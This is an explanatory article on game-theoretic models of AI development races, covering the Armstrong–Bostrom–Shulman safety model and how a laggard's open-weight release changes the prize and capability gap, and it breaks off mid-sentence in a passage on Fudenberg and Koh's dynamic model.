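# Capability gap versus prize size in formal models of AI races

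## What an AI race model describes, and what a laggard's open release changes

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical description of several developers, which may be companies or states, each trying to build a very powerful AI system before the others. These models borrow from the patent race models that economists have written since the 1970s, and add the possibility that the winning system causes a disaster. The likelihood of disaster depends on how much care the winning developer took. The models show when developers who each act sensibly end up taking more risk than any of them would have liked.

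*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the founding model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets a payoff between 0 and 1, which is lower the more the team minds losing (its "enmity"). Here and below, the prize is how much better it is for a developer to finish first than to let a rival do so, which means a developer that does not care who wins has no prize and no reason to hurry.

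Domingos and Han devised a game that shows the trade-off even more plainly, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reuses it to study how language models play. Two companies move along a track. In each round a company picks Safe, which costs money and moves it 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves it 1.5 steps and raises its chance of a setback at the end. Neither company knows how many rounds the race will last, and whoever is further along when it stops takes a prize of 100. A company that suffers the setback loses everything it earned, including the prize. After ten rounds a company that always chose Safe is at 10 and one that always chose Unsafe is at 15, so a careful company needs either a head start or a careful rival. The setback hits only the company that took the risk, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a disaster is equally bad whoever causes it.

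The leader is the developer with the most capable system, and a laggard is any developer behind it. The capability gap, or lead, is the difference in capability between the leader and its nearest rival. Contenders are the developers that could still finish first.

### Equilibrium between two developers

Modellers predict what the developers will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each participant, where nobody can gain by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The definition identifies stable outcomes but does not rank them, and a stable outcome can be bad for everyone involved.

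Roussel and colleagues also describe a game in which two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, and the same arithmetic applies to two companies developing AI. Each player either pauses or races. A win by a player that races brings a 15 percent risk of disaster, and a win by one that pauses brings none. Suppose the two are equally capable and a disaster is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins about 82 percent of the time at one of the levels of technological uncertainty in the paper. The table gives the first developer's expected payoff for two sizes of prize. If there is no disaster, the loser gets nothing when the prize is 1 and 0.8 when the prize is 0.2.

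| First developer | Second developer | Payoff to the first, prize 1 | Payoff to the first, prize 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | pauses | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| races | pauses | 0.695 | 0.841 |
| pauses | races | 0.182 | 0.738 |
| races | races | 0.425 | 0.765 |

When the prize is 1, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 0.695 rather than 0.500 if the other pauses, and 0.425 rather than 0.182 if the other races. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race, and each gets 0.425 instead of the 0.500 that a joint pause would have given.

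With a prize of 0.2, racing is no longer a developer's best response to a rival that pauses, though it is still the best response to a rival that races. There are now two equilibria, as with the coffee shops, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Solving the same equations for other prize values shows that a joint pause becomes stable once the prize is below about 0.39. Below about 0.10, a developer prefers to pause even while its rival races.

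The size of the capability gap also affects the risk of disaster. Suppose the prize is 1 again, but the leader is so far ahead that it would win 99 times in 100 if both took the same care. Racing then gains the leader almost nothing and exposes it to the 15 percent risk, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races because it has little to lose, but it wins only about 4 percent of the time. The overall chance of disaster is under 1 percent, compared with 15 percent between equals.

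These thresholds depend on the assumed 15 percent and on the formula for who wins, so they should not be applied to real companies. The directions of the effects depend less on these assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose any safety level instead of one of two, and they also find that risk falls as the prize shrinks and as the leader's margin grows. They suggest how developers could reach a bad equilibrium without anyone planning it. One team reduces its safety slightly, the others do the same, and the cuts continue until no team gains from another.

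### What an open-weight release does

The weights of an AI model are the numerical parameters that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. Most leading developers keep theirs private and sell access through an application or a programming interface. In an open-weight release the developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out, such a release is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. It need not make the model open source in the full sense, since the training code and data often stay private. A current example of a close open-weight rival is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI: when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 64 days earlier, by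 the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

A laggard's open release affects prices most directly. Buyers gain a substitute with little or no licence fee. They still have to pay someone to run it, but any firm with suitable hardware can do so. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that once the weights are public, the cost of renting chips limits what anyone can charge for serving the model. The leader then has to keep its own price near that limit, allowing for whatever its model does better. This pressure on the leader's price doesn't require many customers to switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) draws on bargaining theory to argue that a credible open release constrains a closed provider even if the open model has no market share, because every buyer can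 now threaten to leave.

The leader loses rents, the profits above the competitive level that it earned because nobody could match its model. A price cut is only a rough sign of that loss, because rents may not fall if costs fall too. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) describes a series of cuts in the summer and autumn of 2026. Woolf names open-weight substitutes as one source of pressure, but he also sees the two companies responding to each other's cuts, and in at least one case Anthropic attributed a lower price to a model that needed less computing power.

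There is also a limit to how much a free substitute can take from the leader. Taboga argues that open weights redistribute rents within the industry more than they eliminate them. Customers buy a working service, and the leader may keep them through its distribution, bundled products, spare serving capacity or the trust built into existing contracts. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, exceeded its serving capacity. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a firm building a product on one model learns how that model behaves. Some of this knowledge is useless with another model, so the firm may stay even when a rival becomes easier to adopt.

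Publication also lets other developers build on the weights. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model this directly in *Why Open Source?*. Each player in their race has a position and decides whether to open its model. Opening it moves the player forward somewhat, through outside fixes and easier recruitment, and also moves every other player forward. Each player's payoff is its position minus its best competitor's.

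In an invented example, the leader stands at 10, a laggard at 6 and a third developer at 5. When the laggard opens its model, it gains 1 from outside contributions, the leader gains 0.2 and the third developer gains 1.5, so the positions become 10.2, 7 and 6.5. The laggard, still the leader's nearest rival, is better off because it now trails by 3.2 instead of 4. The third developer's gap to the leader falls from 5 to 3.7. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that players far behind have the most reason to open. That conclusion relies on the assumption that a leader learns little from a laggard's model, which is plausible when the gap is wide but less so when it is two months.

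The laggard closed most of its distance to the leader when it trained the model, before it published anything. Publishing the weights adds only what outsiders contribute afterwards and what other developers do with the model. Laggards can also catch up without anyone releasing weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratories that reverse-engineer a leader's advances or train on its model's outputs.

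If enough developers move up in this way, the number of contenders rises. But downloading a model does not make anyone a contender. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Derivatives typically adapt a model to a particular use. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. A release adds a contender only when a developer has money and chips on that scale but lacked the knowledge contained in the weights.

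Finally, an open release lets everyone test the model and see how close the laggard has come. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams mostly take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. However, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain pacing, meaning development no faster than safety work can keep up with. It is therefore unclear whether the information from a release raises or lowers risk. The effect may also be small, because much of the information can come out before the weights do. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported the model's price and near-frontier scores on 23 October, when Moonshot was selling access and had only promised the weights. Rivals had this information for twelve days before anyone could download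 the model.

### The visible gap and the true gap

Outsiders can measure the gap between models on public sale, but the race depends on the gap between developers' best systems, including unreleased ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes the same point in a formal model of a race, where rivals observe a developer's internal capabilities only after a lag.

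The lag between training a model and releasing it can be long. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for a more recent Anthropic model. If a leader holds each model back for 114 days while a laggard publishes at once, a visible gap of 64 days corresponds to a true gap of 178. The measured gap also depends on the index used. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts the top open-weight model on a cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. A release can therefore greatly shrink the visible gap while the true gap hardly changes, and developers who respond to the visible gap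 may speed up anyway.

### The prize and the number of contenders

Competition affects both the prize and the number of contenders. The prize is what winning is worth to a developer, while the number of contenders affects how likely each one is to win and how much a little extra speed improves its chances. A company that sells a cheap copy of last year's best model lowers the leader's rents but can't finish first, while a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing is a contender but doesn't affect prices. An open release can add both kinds of competitor. This matters for safety because Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams raise the danger in most settings, while a smaller prize always lowers it.

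None of these models includes both safety choices and open releases. Mladenovic and colleagues model the decision to open a model but give their players no choice about safety, while Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues model safety but not releases. To study a laggard's release in a safety race, one has to add it as an outside change that shrinks the prize, narrows the capability gap and perhaps adds contenders.

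A laggard's open release makes developers more careful by reducing the prize and less careful by narrowing the capability gap, so its net effect depends on which of these is larger. In the two-player game, if a release took the leader from near-certain victory to an even contest and the prize stayed at its starting value of 1, both developers would race. The prize would have to fall by about 61 percent before a joint pause could hold, and by about 90 percent before pausing was the only equilibrium. Those are large falls to expect from lower profits on models already on the market, especially since those profits are only part of what a developer hopes to gain by finishing first.

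## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model: safety as the lead divided by the prize

The break-even figures for the two-player game assume that each player can only race or pause. Armstrong and colleagues instead let each team choose any degree of caution. If every team knows how capable the others are, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the prize. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued the model as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

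### Capability, safety and enmity

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, which is its probability of avoiding a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

The letter e stands for enmity, but it is also the size of the prize, since a team gets 1 if it wins and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. A company with no hostility toward its competitors still has an e close to 1 if the first to finish takes the whole market. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of e = 0.4, which means that a rival's win is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. They also show that multiplying the payoffs of the winner and the losers by the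 same factor changes nobody's choice. Doubling the technology's value to everyone, whoever builds it, therefore doesn't increase the risk in this model, which rises only when winning becomes more valuable relative to losing.

Moving from no precautions to total safety lowers a team's score by exactly 1 point, so one extra unit of capability offsets it. The model doesn't include time, but a lead in months can be roughly converted into units of capability. If total safety would delay a developer by six months, a two-month lead is worth about a third of a unit.

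The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. At µ = 10, it helps only a tenth as much as that move, so a weak team can rarely make up the difference by being reckless. Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher µ reduces the risk in every version of the model. They doubt that anyone can change µ much, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

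Teams in this model have selfish reasons to want some safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book about advanced AI, explains that if precautions had only drawbacks for the team taking them, no team would take any, whatever the competition. A team that wins with no safety (s = 0) gains nothing, because disaster is then certain. Each team must therefore balance its chance of winning against the value of what it would win.

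### When every team knows every capability

Let Δ (delta) be the lead over the second-ranked team, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The second team has two options. It can stay behind, in which case the leader wins and the second team's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Or it can overtake. It starts Δ behind, so it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ as well. Overtaking pays only if

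s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which rearranges to es > Δ, or

s > Δ/e.

The quantity es is what the second team gains by taking the leader's place at the leader's level of safety, and Δ is the extra risk of disaster it has to accept to do so. When the leader is very careful, the second team has a lot to gain by overtaking and will accept that risk.

The leader therefore cannot raise its safety level above Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. It has no reason to go below Δ/e, since it wins at that level and less safety would only reduce the value of winning. It chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if the lead is at least as large as e. Lower-ranked teams are further behind, so if overtaking isn't worthwhile for the second team, it isn't worthwhile for them.

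If the leader has capability 0.9, the second team has 0.6, and e = 0.5, then the lead is 0.3 and the leader's safety level is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the second team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5, compared with 0.4 for staying behind. When the leader chooses 0.6, both options are worth 0.3 to the second team, and it stays behind.

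The original report doesn't give the laggard's safety level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it by solving a more general race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. As the role of luck approaches zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the laggard's approaches (1 − e) times that. In the example, the laggard chooses 0.3, which gives both teams a score of 0.3, and the leader wins the tie. If the leader took any further precaution, its score would fall below the laggard's and it would lose the race.

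The 2013 model's rules also permit worse equilibria. In one, the laggard takes no precautions, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and neither can gain by changing its level alone. But the laggard has no good reason to drop its precautions, because a safety level of 0 never gives it more than 0.3 would, and gives it less if it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the general version has only one equilibrium at any given level of luck.

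In the formula s = Δ/e, the leader's safety s depends only on the ratio of the lead Δ to the prize e. If a release halves the lead from 0.3 to 0.15 and also halves the prize from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety stays at 0.6. The absolute level of capability has no effect, so two teams 0.3 apart behave the same whether both are advanced or both are primitive.

Because s cannot exceed 1, a leader with a lead of 0.8 and a prize of 0.5 is already at total safety, and its lead could fall to 0.5 before it had any reason to cut precautions. If two teams are exactly equal, Δ = 0, so for any prize above zero, however small, the leader's safety is 0 and disaster is certain. By contrast, equal rivals in the two-player game of Roussel and colleagues can sustain a joint pause once the prize is small enough.

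A smaller prize can benefit even the leader. Its expected payoff equals its safety level, Δ/e, which rises as e falls. Bova and colleagues use this to analyse a Windfall Clause, under which developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the teams in the example pledge half, and value each donated unit at 0.6 of a unit kept. A safe win is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.55 to the loser. The 0.25 difference is about 31 percent of the winner's payoff, so the clause has the same effect on safety as lowering e from 0.5 to 0.31. The leader's safety rises from 0.6 to 0.96 and its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.77, even though it gives away half its winnings.

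### When capabilities are hidden

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They regard this as close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, because organisations had a clear idea of their resources but did not know how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

With nothing to tell them apart, all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, whatever the number of teams. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the cut brings an expected gain of εes/µ. It also has a cost. If the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its win is now less safe by ε, and the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

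es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The number of teams enters the model only through the loss. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so its missing precautions are unlikely to matter, and it loses less by cutting them. The prize and the number of teams appear only as the product en, so doubling the number of teams is exactly as dangerous as doubling the prize.

In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues look for a common rule, s(x), under which a more capable team always has the higher score. A team then wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which happens with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

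Again let the team cut its safety by ε. It now overtakes some rivals that are slightly more capable. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, scores rise at the rate 1 − s′, so the cut is enough to overtake rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. This adds

ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)µⁿ⁻¹)

to its chance of winning, and each additional win is again worth es. The loss is ε times the chance that it would have won anyway, or ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain equal to loss and cancelling the common factors leaves

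es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x.

Try a rule in which safety is proportional to capability, s = ax. The equation then requires ea(n − 1) = 1 − a, which gives a = 1/(en − e + 1). The rule is therefore

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With three teams and e = 0.5, each team's safety level is half its capability. The strongest teams take the most care because they expect to win and would lose the most if they caused a disaster. A weak team wins only if all the others are weaker, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

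### The probability of disaster

The formulas so far give the safety of particular teams. To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. In the table below, T is en − e + 1, the capability at which a team that knows only its own position becomes totally safe.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Disaster probability when µ is low | Disaster probability when µ is high |
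|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Their own | x/T | 1 − µn/((n + 1)T), for µ < T | Tⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

The entries for low µ follow from two averages. The highest of n random capabilities between 0 and µ is on average µn/(n + 1), and dividing this by T gives the winner's average safety when teams know only their own capability. The average distance between the highest and second highest is µ/(n + 1), and dividing this by e gives the winner's average safety when capabilities are public. The entries for high µ are more complicated because some winners reach total safety, after which more capability or a larger lead doesn't reduce the risk further.

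Setting µ = 1 gives these disaster probabilities:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

These risks are very high because µ = 1, which lets recklessness make up for any lack of ability. They are not forecasts, and the comparisons between rows are more informative than the levels. With three teams, halving the prize halves the risk if no team knows any capability, even its own. It cuts the risk by a little under a third if capabilities are public, and by only a sixth if each team knows just its own.

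The two right-hand columns are identical when e = 1, because T then equals n and the average safety is µ/(n + 1) under either formula. They differ when e falls, because e divides the whole lead in the public case but affects only part of T in the private case. T never falls below 1, however small the prize becomes.

With three teams and µ = 1, the risk in the private case approaches 0.25, not zero, as the prize approaches zero. The teams' scores become almost equal, so a tiny cut in safety is enough to overtake many rivals. If one team alone became more careful, a weaker and less careful team would win instead. If the prize were exactly zero, total safety for everyone would also be an equilibrium, but it is not one for any positive prize, however small. The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues derive for a race partly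 decided by luck, safety in the private case rises to 1 as the prize approaches zero.

### How the number of teams changes the risk

More teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public and when nobody knows any capability, though for different reasons, unless µ is high enough for everyone to choose total safety anyway. In the public case, s = Δ/e does not depend on the number of teams, n. Adding teams matters only because it usually brings the second team closer to the leader. The average lead shrinks from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five. A newcomer well behind the second team does not affect s. An open-weight release that creates several distant followers would therefore not change the leader's safety, but one that lifted a single team close to the leader could reduce it substantially.

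When teams know only their own capability, extra teams increase the risk at low µ but can reduce it at high µ. Armstrong and colleagues show this for two and five teams at e = 0.5. The crossover, calculated from the formulas, is at a µ of about 3.8. At µ = 5, the disaster probability is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

At such a high µ, only teams in the lower part of the capability range take any risk. With two teams, those below 1.5 do so, and one of them wins only if both teams are below 1.5, which has a probability of 9 percent. With five teams, the threshold rises to 3 because more competition makes middling teams take risks too. But a risk-taking team wins only if all five are below the threshold, which has a probability of just under 8 percent. A risk-taking winner also tends to be closer to the threshold when it has beaten four rivals instead of one, so it falls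 short of total safety by a sixth on average, compared with a third with two teams.

The advantage doesn't last as the field grows. Each additional team raises the threshold, and by the ninth it has reached 5, the top of the range, where the probability of disaster is 10 percent. If capabilities were public instead, going from two teams to five at the same µ and e would raise the risk from about 10 to 22 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow be kept from remembering each other's capabilities.

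### Simplifying assumptions

All teams in the model have the same e, but the e in s = Δ/e is the laggard's prize, because the inequality behind the formula describes the second team's decision. The leader's own prize drops out, since the leader wins anyway and would always rather win than lose to a less careful rival. If an open release reduces the leader's e from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves the laggard's at 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.3 still chooses a safety level of 0.6. When capabilities are public, lower profits for the leader make the race safer only if they also reduce what the laggard expects to gain by overtaking. When capabilities are hidden, any team might win, so every team's prize affects safety.

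Teams in the model also earn nothing from the systems they build before the race ends. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, each firm earns profits until a disaster happens, and these profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The 2013 model can represent a price cut on current AI systems only if the cut changes what the teams expect to get at the end.

Each team chooses its safety level once, so a leader cannot start carefully and speed up when a rival comes close, and a trailing team cannot give up halfway. Roussel and colleagues, whose game has the same limitation, expect that in a race that unfolds over time, a state would pause as long as further safety work benefited it more than getting ahead of its opponent would.

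The model assumes that only one team wins and that only the winner's precautions affect safety. In reality, a losing team might go on to build its own system, or cause an accident while testing an early version. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. For two states with µ = 1 and e = 1 that know nothing about their capabilities, safety is 0.5 if only the winner's precautions count and the state with the higher score always wins. If both states' precautions count equally, safety drops to 0.25, because each state's precautions slow it down just as much but determine only half of overall safety.

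Miles Brundage, in comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces, said the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and questioned whether safety and capability trade off. Customers may reward careful companies, and systems that work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. This objection affects the model's numbers more than its logic. If full safety lowered a team's score by only half a point, a laggard would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader could keep a safety level of 2Δ/e. If safety did not lower the score at all, there would be no race to the bottom.

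Finally, when capabilities are public, the leader in the model always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a "strong assumption" and replace it with a decisiveness parameter, m, which sets how strongly a small advantage in score raises the chance of winning. At m = 10, a team that is 0.1 ahead in score wins about 73 percent of the time. They take the race for the atomic bomb as a case in which decisiveness rose. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and the American project was putting speed first.

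When luck affects who wins, disaster is no longer certain in a race between two equally capable teams. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4, and each additional win is worth es, where e is the prize. The team already wins half the time, and the cut makes those wins less safe by ε, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss balance when ems/4 = 1/2, which gives s = 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1. At m = 10, the safety level is 0.2 with a prize of 1 and 0.4 with a prize of 0.5. A smaller prize therefore makes equal rivals more careful, provided that neither can be sure a slight advantage will decide the race.

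## What counts as the prize: first place, second place and what a disaster destroys

The formula s = Δ/e uses a single number, e, for the prize. An open release affects e indirectly, by changing what a developer can earn by finishing first and what it can earn by finishing second. These two amounts can change to different degrees or in opposite directions, so we can't tell whether a release makes the race safer just from how far the leader's profits fall.

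### Separate payoffs for winning, losing and disaster

Suppose a developer gets W if it wins safely, L if a rival wins safely, and −K if there is a disaster. A payoff of 0 means the developer gains nothing from the race but keeps everything it already has, so K is the value of the part a disaster would destroy, such as a company's existing business or the lives of the people who run it. The formula below extends the overtaking argument of Armstrong and colleagues to these payoffs, but is not one of their published results.

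As before, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. If the second team stays behind, its expected payoff is

sL − (1 − s)K.

To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of just under

(s − Δ)W − (1 − s + Δ)K.

Overtaking pays if the second expression is larger. Most of the terms in K cancel, which leaves

s(W − L) > Δ(W + K).

The left side is what the second team gains by taking first place at the leader's level of safety. The right side is the extra probability of disaster, Δ, multiplied by everything a winner would lose in one. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking doesn't pay:

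s = Δ(W + K)/(W − L), up to a maximum of 1.

Comparing this with s = Δ/e gives

e = (W − L)/(W + K).

Enmity is the prize divided by the stake, which is everything the winner would lose in a disaster. A release that reduces the prize makes developers more careful only if it reduces the stake by a smaller percentage.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. With separate payoffs, e exceeds 1 when L is below −K. This preference is hard to imagine for a company, but less so for a government that expects a rival's victory to end its independence.

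### Four ways a release can change the payoffs

In the first case, K = 0, so a disaster destroys only the winnings. The table shows the leader's safety before and after each of four invented releases, with the lead held at 0.3.

| Effect of the release | W | L | e | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place loses value | 10 → 6 | 2 → 2 | 0.80 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.45 |
| Both places lose half their value | 10 → 5 | 2 → 1 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
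| First place loses value, second place gains | 10 → 6 | 2 → 3 | 0.80 → 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.60 |
| First place loses a little, second place almost everything | 10 → 8 | 5 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.88 | 0.60 → 0.34 |

When only first place loses value, the prize halves from 8 to 4, but e falls by only a sixth, because the winner also has less to lose in a disaster and this offsets most of the fall in the prize. If the release also shrank the lead by more than a sixth, the leader would be less careful than before.

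When both places lose half their value, e doesn't change at all, because the release only multiplies every payoff by the same factor.

Second place can be worth more if a losing developer can build on the free weights. It could drop its own expensive model and sell services based on the open one. That makes losing less bad, and e falls by more than a third even though W is no lower than in the first row. This only works if the free weights are still worth something after a rival has won, which is doubtful if the winner's system is far better than any open model.

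In the last row, a runner-up that made a decent profit selling a slightly weaker model at a lower price loses that business to a free model of similar quality. The combined value of the two places falls from 15 to 9, yet the leader's safety drops from 0.60 to 0.34, because second place is now worth much less to the runner-up. Lower profits across an industry can therefore increase risk-taking even if the capability gap stays the same.

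For every dollar that W falls, L can fall by up to 1 − e dollars before enmity, e, rises. At an enmity of 0.8, that is only 20 cents. Second place can therefore lose less before the release backfires if the race is already close to winner-takes-all.

These effects change in size when K is positive. With K = 10, halving the value of both places lowers e from 0.40 to 0.27, because the existing assets at risk don't shrink with the winnings. Ruining second place still raises e, from 0.25 to 0.39. As K becomes very large, the stake hardly depends on W, and e becomes almost proportional to the prize. So developers who think a disaster would kill them should respond more strongly to a smaller prize than those who think they would only lose their winnings.

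As with e, the second team's W, L and K matter, not the leader's. Polborn (2025) reaches a related result in *Competitively Irresponsible* for players who compete through an unsafe activity that ruins all of them if its level passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium, so cutting a more cautious developer's profits need not reduce the danger.

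### Banks with less to lose

Economists have long debated whether lower profits make banks reckless. In the United States the government insures deposits, and for decades it charged banks a fixed rate regardless of their risks. A bank could gamble with insured deposits, keep the profits if the gamble succeeded and leave much of the loss to the insurer if it failed. A bank's licence, or charter, is valuable if limited competition lets the bank earn more than a normal return. A valuable charter gave the owners a reason to avoid such gambles, because they would lose that value if the bank failed.

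Suppose a bank can earn 4 for certain, or take a gamble that earns 10 half the time and closes the bank the other half. If the charter is worth 6, playing safe is worth 4 + 6 = 10 and gambling is worth (10 + 6) / 2 = 8. If competition reduces the charter's value to 1, playing safe is worth 5 and gambling is worth 5.5. The bank now does better by gambling because it has less to lose if it closes, even though the gamble's odds and payout haven't changed.

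In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) used this argument to explain why deposit insurance worked well for most of its fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that competition had lowered charter values, and that banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. Keeley tested this on 85 large American bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986 and found that risk rose as charter values fell. A 1988 working paper of the same title describes this sample.

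Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) and Repullo (2004) later built formal models of the mechanism. As Furlong and Kwan (2005) explain in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, supervisors in such models close a bank when the capital on its books is too low. The charter isn't on the books, but the owners lose it if the bank is closed, so they hold extra capital and avoid risks that might lead to closure.

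The evidence since then is weaker. Furlong and Kwan studied American banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value clearly restrained risk-taking in the earlier years. The effect then faded, although average charter values had risen substantially. They attribute this to banks holding more capital by then, and to supervisors and investors having become better at penalising risk. They also trace charter values largely to a bank's size and efficiency, so a valuable charter doesn't prove that competition is weak. Other studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results. Weak competition could also increase risk, because it lets banks charge borrowers more, and borrowers with expensive loans have more reason to gamble.

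In the race formula, an AI company's existing business corresponds to the charter and belongs in K, at least while its current models keep selling. Suppose the second team starts with W = 10, L = 2 and K = 10, so e = 0.40. A release then lowers W to 6 and destroys most of the team's existing business, which lowers K to 2. The prize halves from 8 to 4, but the stake falls by more than half, from 20 to 8, so e rises to 0.50. If K had stayed at 10, the same fall in W would have reduced e to 0.25.

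The comparison with banking is limited because a careful AI developer can lose everything in a disaster that a rival causes, whereas a careful bank usually keeps its charter when a reckless competitor fails. The developer's existing business therefore makes it more cautious only to the extent that its own haste would add to the risk, which is why K is multiplied by Δ in the overtaking condition.

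### When an equal cut in profits changes nothing

Developers in the Armstrong model choose a safety level once and receive one payoff at the end. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead ask how long two firms will keep scaling up a dangerous technology while profiting from it. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm permanently stops. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

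As long as either firm pushes the frontier forward, there is some risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. The hazard rate is the probability of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It stays constant or rises as the technology advances. Once both firms stop, the risk disappears, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

Suppose a firm's future profits are worth 1,000, and another month of scaling would raise them by 3 percent at a 2 percent risk of disaster. The firm expects to gain about 30 and lose about 20, so it continues. It stops when the proportional gain from further scaling has fallen to the hazard rate. In the notation of the paper, where π is the firm's profit, t its own technology and λ the hazard rate, it stops when

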